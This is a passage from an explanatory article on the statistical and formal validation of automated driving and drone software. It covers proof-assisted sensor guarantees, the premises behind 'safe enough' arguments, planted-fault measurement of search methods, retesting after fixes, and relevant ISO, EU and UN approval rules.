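If the radar and the laser are both accurate to 0.1 metres, the middle of the three readings is too, whatever the camera reports. The researchers used Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove this and the logic of the braking controller. About 35% of the scenarios met the conditions for both sensors and needed no simulation, so all eight hours of testing went to the other 65%.

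Across the whole space, the measured distance therefore stays accurate with a probability of at least 95.59%. Subtracting 1 percentage point for the brakes leaves 94.59%, at 99.8% confidence. When the researchers instead spent the eight hours testing perception across the whole space, the lower bound was 91.55%. This second bound still relies on assumptions about the brakes and speedometer, although the researchers present it as the result of testing without the sensor guarantees.

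The published counts cast some doubt on the improvement. In the test across the whole space, the measured distance stayed accurate in 3,374 of 3,594 valid runs, or 93.9%. That is below the combined analysis's minimum of 95.59% for the same requirement, and the gap is too large to be chance. This is possibly because the simulated radar or laser sometimes broke its assumed guarantee. If so, the 94.59% doesn't hold even in this simulation.

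The drone example shows how much such a result can depend on assumptions. The researchers raised the lower bound from 99.61% to 99.81% by assuming guarantees for the position sensors and for the drone's response to wind. Of the 3,718 scenarios counted as passes for the higher bound, only 1,738 were simulated flights. The other 1,980 were counted because a proof covered them, and that proof applies only if the assumed guarantees hold. Both examples simulated sensors with formulas that added errors to the true values, so neither tested software on images.

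### From "no failure found" to "safe enough"

Practitioners don't have a settled way to argue that they have tested enough. The highest rating among the 12 open questions in the company survey by Song and colleagues was 4.4 out of 5, and one of the questions that received it was how to argue that testing of an end-to-end driving system is complete. The researchers' literature search on that question returned 159 papers, of which they judged one relevant.

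Part of the difficulty is that the argument needs several premises, and a clean search supports only one of them:

1. The specification covers the failures that matter. A car that never sets off keeps more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian in every run. The drone's requirements avoided this problem by demanding progress as well as clearance.

2. The scenario program can produce the dangerous situations. The one for the right turn, for example, has no pedestrian who turns back.

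3. The parameter ranges match the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the system is meant to operate. Suppose 2% of the right turns in the ODD have a value outside the ranges. Even if the limit inside the ranges is 0.3%, the overall failure probability could be as high as 2.3%. Recorded drives can expose such gaps. The list of traffic conflicts from which Yildiz and colleagues built their coverage tool has 95 entries, and a tester can check which of them the scenario programs include.

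4. The program's frequencies are realistic. If half of all pedestrians set off after 10 to 11 seconds, but the program gives that second a probability of one eighth, failures there are four times as common in traffic as in the test. A limit of 0.3% then becomes 1.2%.

5. A pass in simulation means a pass on the road, which the comparisons with test tracks and more detailed simulators give reason to doubt.

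6. The search would have found failures if there were any. For independent random runs, the formula $1-\delta^{1/N}$ replaces this premise with a number. For an optimiser, the tester needs other evidence.

A tester who is 90% sure of each of the six premises, and treats them as independent, should be only 53% sure that all six are true.

Even if they all hold, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a car meets a hesitating pedestrian once every 100 miles. A limit of 0.3% then allows up to 30 violations per million miles. For comparison, Zhong and colleagues cite 4.1 accidents per million miles for human drivers. Most violations of a 2.5-metre distance would not be accidents, but the car also has to handle many other situations.

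### Measuring a search with known faults

Software testers sometimes plant faults in a program and count how many their tests catch. The same method can measure how well a search finds failures in a driving system. A tester makes copies of the driving software, each with one fault, such as a half-second delay in braking, a detector that misses pedestrians in a narrow range of angles, or a planner that drops anyone standing still. The tester first confirms that each fault causes a violation somewhere in the parameter space, then runs the same search on every copy with the same budget as in the real test.

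This lets the tester interpret a clean result from the optimiser, which the formula for random runs can't do. Suppose the tester believes there is a 50% chance that the system has a fault of a certain kind. A clean search lowers that chance to 9% if the search finds 90% of such faults, but only to 41% if it finds 30% of them.

A small set of planted faults gives only a rough estimate of the search's success rate. If the search finds 18 of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%. The estimate also applies to real faults only if the planted ones are about as hard to find, and people tend to invent faults they already know how to test for.

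Real faults from the past are probably a better choice. Kim and colleagues patched four faults in Apollo's planner, and a tester could undo such patches one at a time. But the search that first found a fault will naturally do well at finding it again. A fairer measure would use faults found another way, for example in road tests.

### Fixing failures and running the search again

Suppose 20 of 1,000 random runs fail, the developers fix the software, and the same 1,000 scenarios then all pass. This shows that the fixes work at those 20 points and have broken nothing at the other 980. It doesn't justify the 0.3% limit, because the developers changed the software until it passed these tests. If each fix works only close to the point that failed, almost 2% of the space may still fail, and 1,000 new random scenarios would reveal about 20 more failures. Retesting with the same Halton sequence,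 or with a random sampler that starts from the same seed, has the same problem because it repeats the earlier points.

Drawing new scenarios after each change to the software solves most of this problem. If 1% of scenarios fail in every version, each version has about a 5% chance of completing 300 new runs without a failure. After 20 versions, there is a 63% chance that at least one has done so, and the developers will want to release that one. To allow for 20 attempts, the tester can divide $\delta$ by 20. Each version then needs only about 600 runs without a failure, instead of 300, for the same limit of 1%.

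New samples from an old scenario program can also mislead because, after many rounds, the developers may have tuned the planner to pedestrians who walk at 1 metre per second and stop exactly once. The failure rate within the program has then fallen, and the formula gives a correct limit for it, but the program has become a poorer guide to pedestrians in general. A scenario program that the developers have never seen would be a better final test.

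The old scenarios remain useful for catching faults that return. Song and colleagues also describe CoCoMagic, a tool that searches for situations in which a new version of the software breaks rules that the previous version followed. Practitioners thought it could help with this kind of testing. They rated the reuse of safety evidence across frequent software updates at 3.8 out of 5. Contracts for components may help with this reuse. If only the camera software changes, a proof about the braking controller is still valid, and the tester needs to repeat only the tests that involve the camera.

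### Standards and approval rules

ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, deals with hazards that arise although nothing has broken, such as camera software that fails to recognise a pedestrian. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) gives the standard's rule for how far a vehicle must drive without showing hazardous behaviour:

$$\tau=-\frac{\ln\alpha}{A_H}.$$

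Here $A_H$ is the acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour per kilometre and $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of passing a system whose rate is that high. The formula is the same as the one for clean runs, with kilometres in place of simulations. With a rate of one per million kilometres and $\alpha$ at 5%, the vehicle has to drive 3 million kilometres, and it fails the test if a single hazardous event occurs before the end. The developers also have to argue that the routes sufficiently cover known and unknown hazardous scenarios.

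ISO 34502, published in 2022, describes how to use scenarios to evaluate automated driving on motorways and similar roads. It groups the scenarios by what can disturb perception, traffic judgement and vehicle control. The criterion is whether the system avoids collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets the approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Its 2022 version, which later amendments may have changed, requires manufacturers who rely on simulation to show that their simulation tools are credible, including that they are accurate, correct and fit for purpose. It also gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative level of acceptable risk. By the formula for clean runs, demonstrating that level at 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death.

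UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping lets manufacturers use simulation, especially for situations that are hard to stage on a track or in traffic. They must show that the simulation tool is valid for the scenario and compare its results with physical tests. In June 2026 the UN forum adopted global rules for driverless vehicles, after years of UNECE work on an assessment method that combines simulation with track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring of vehicles in service.
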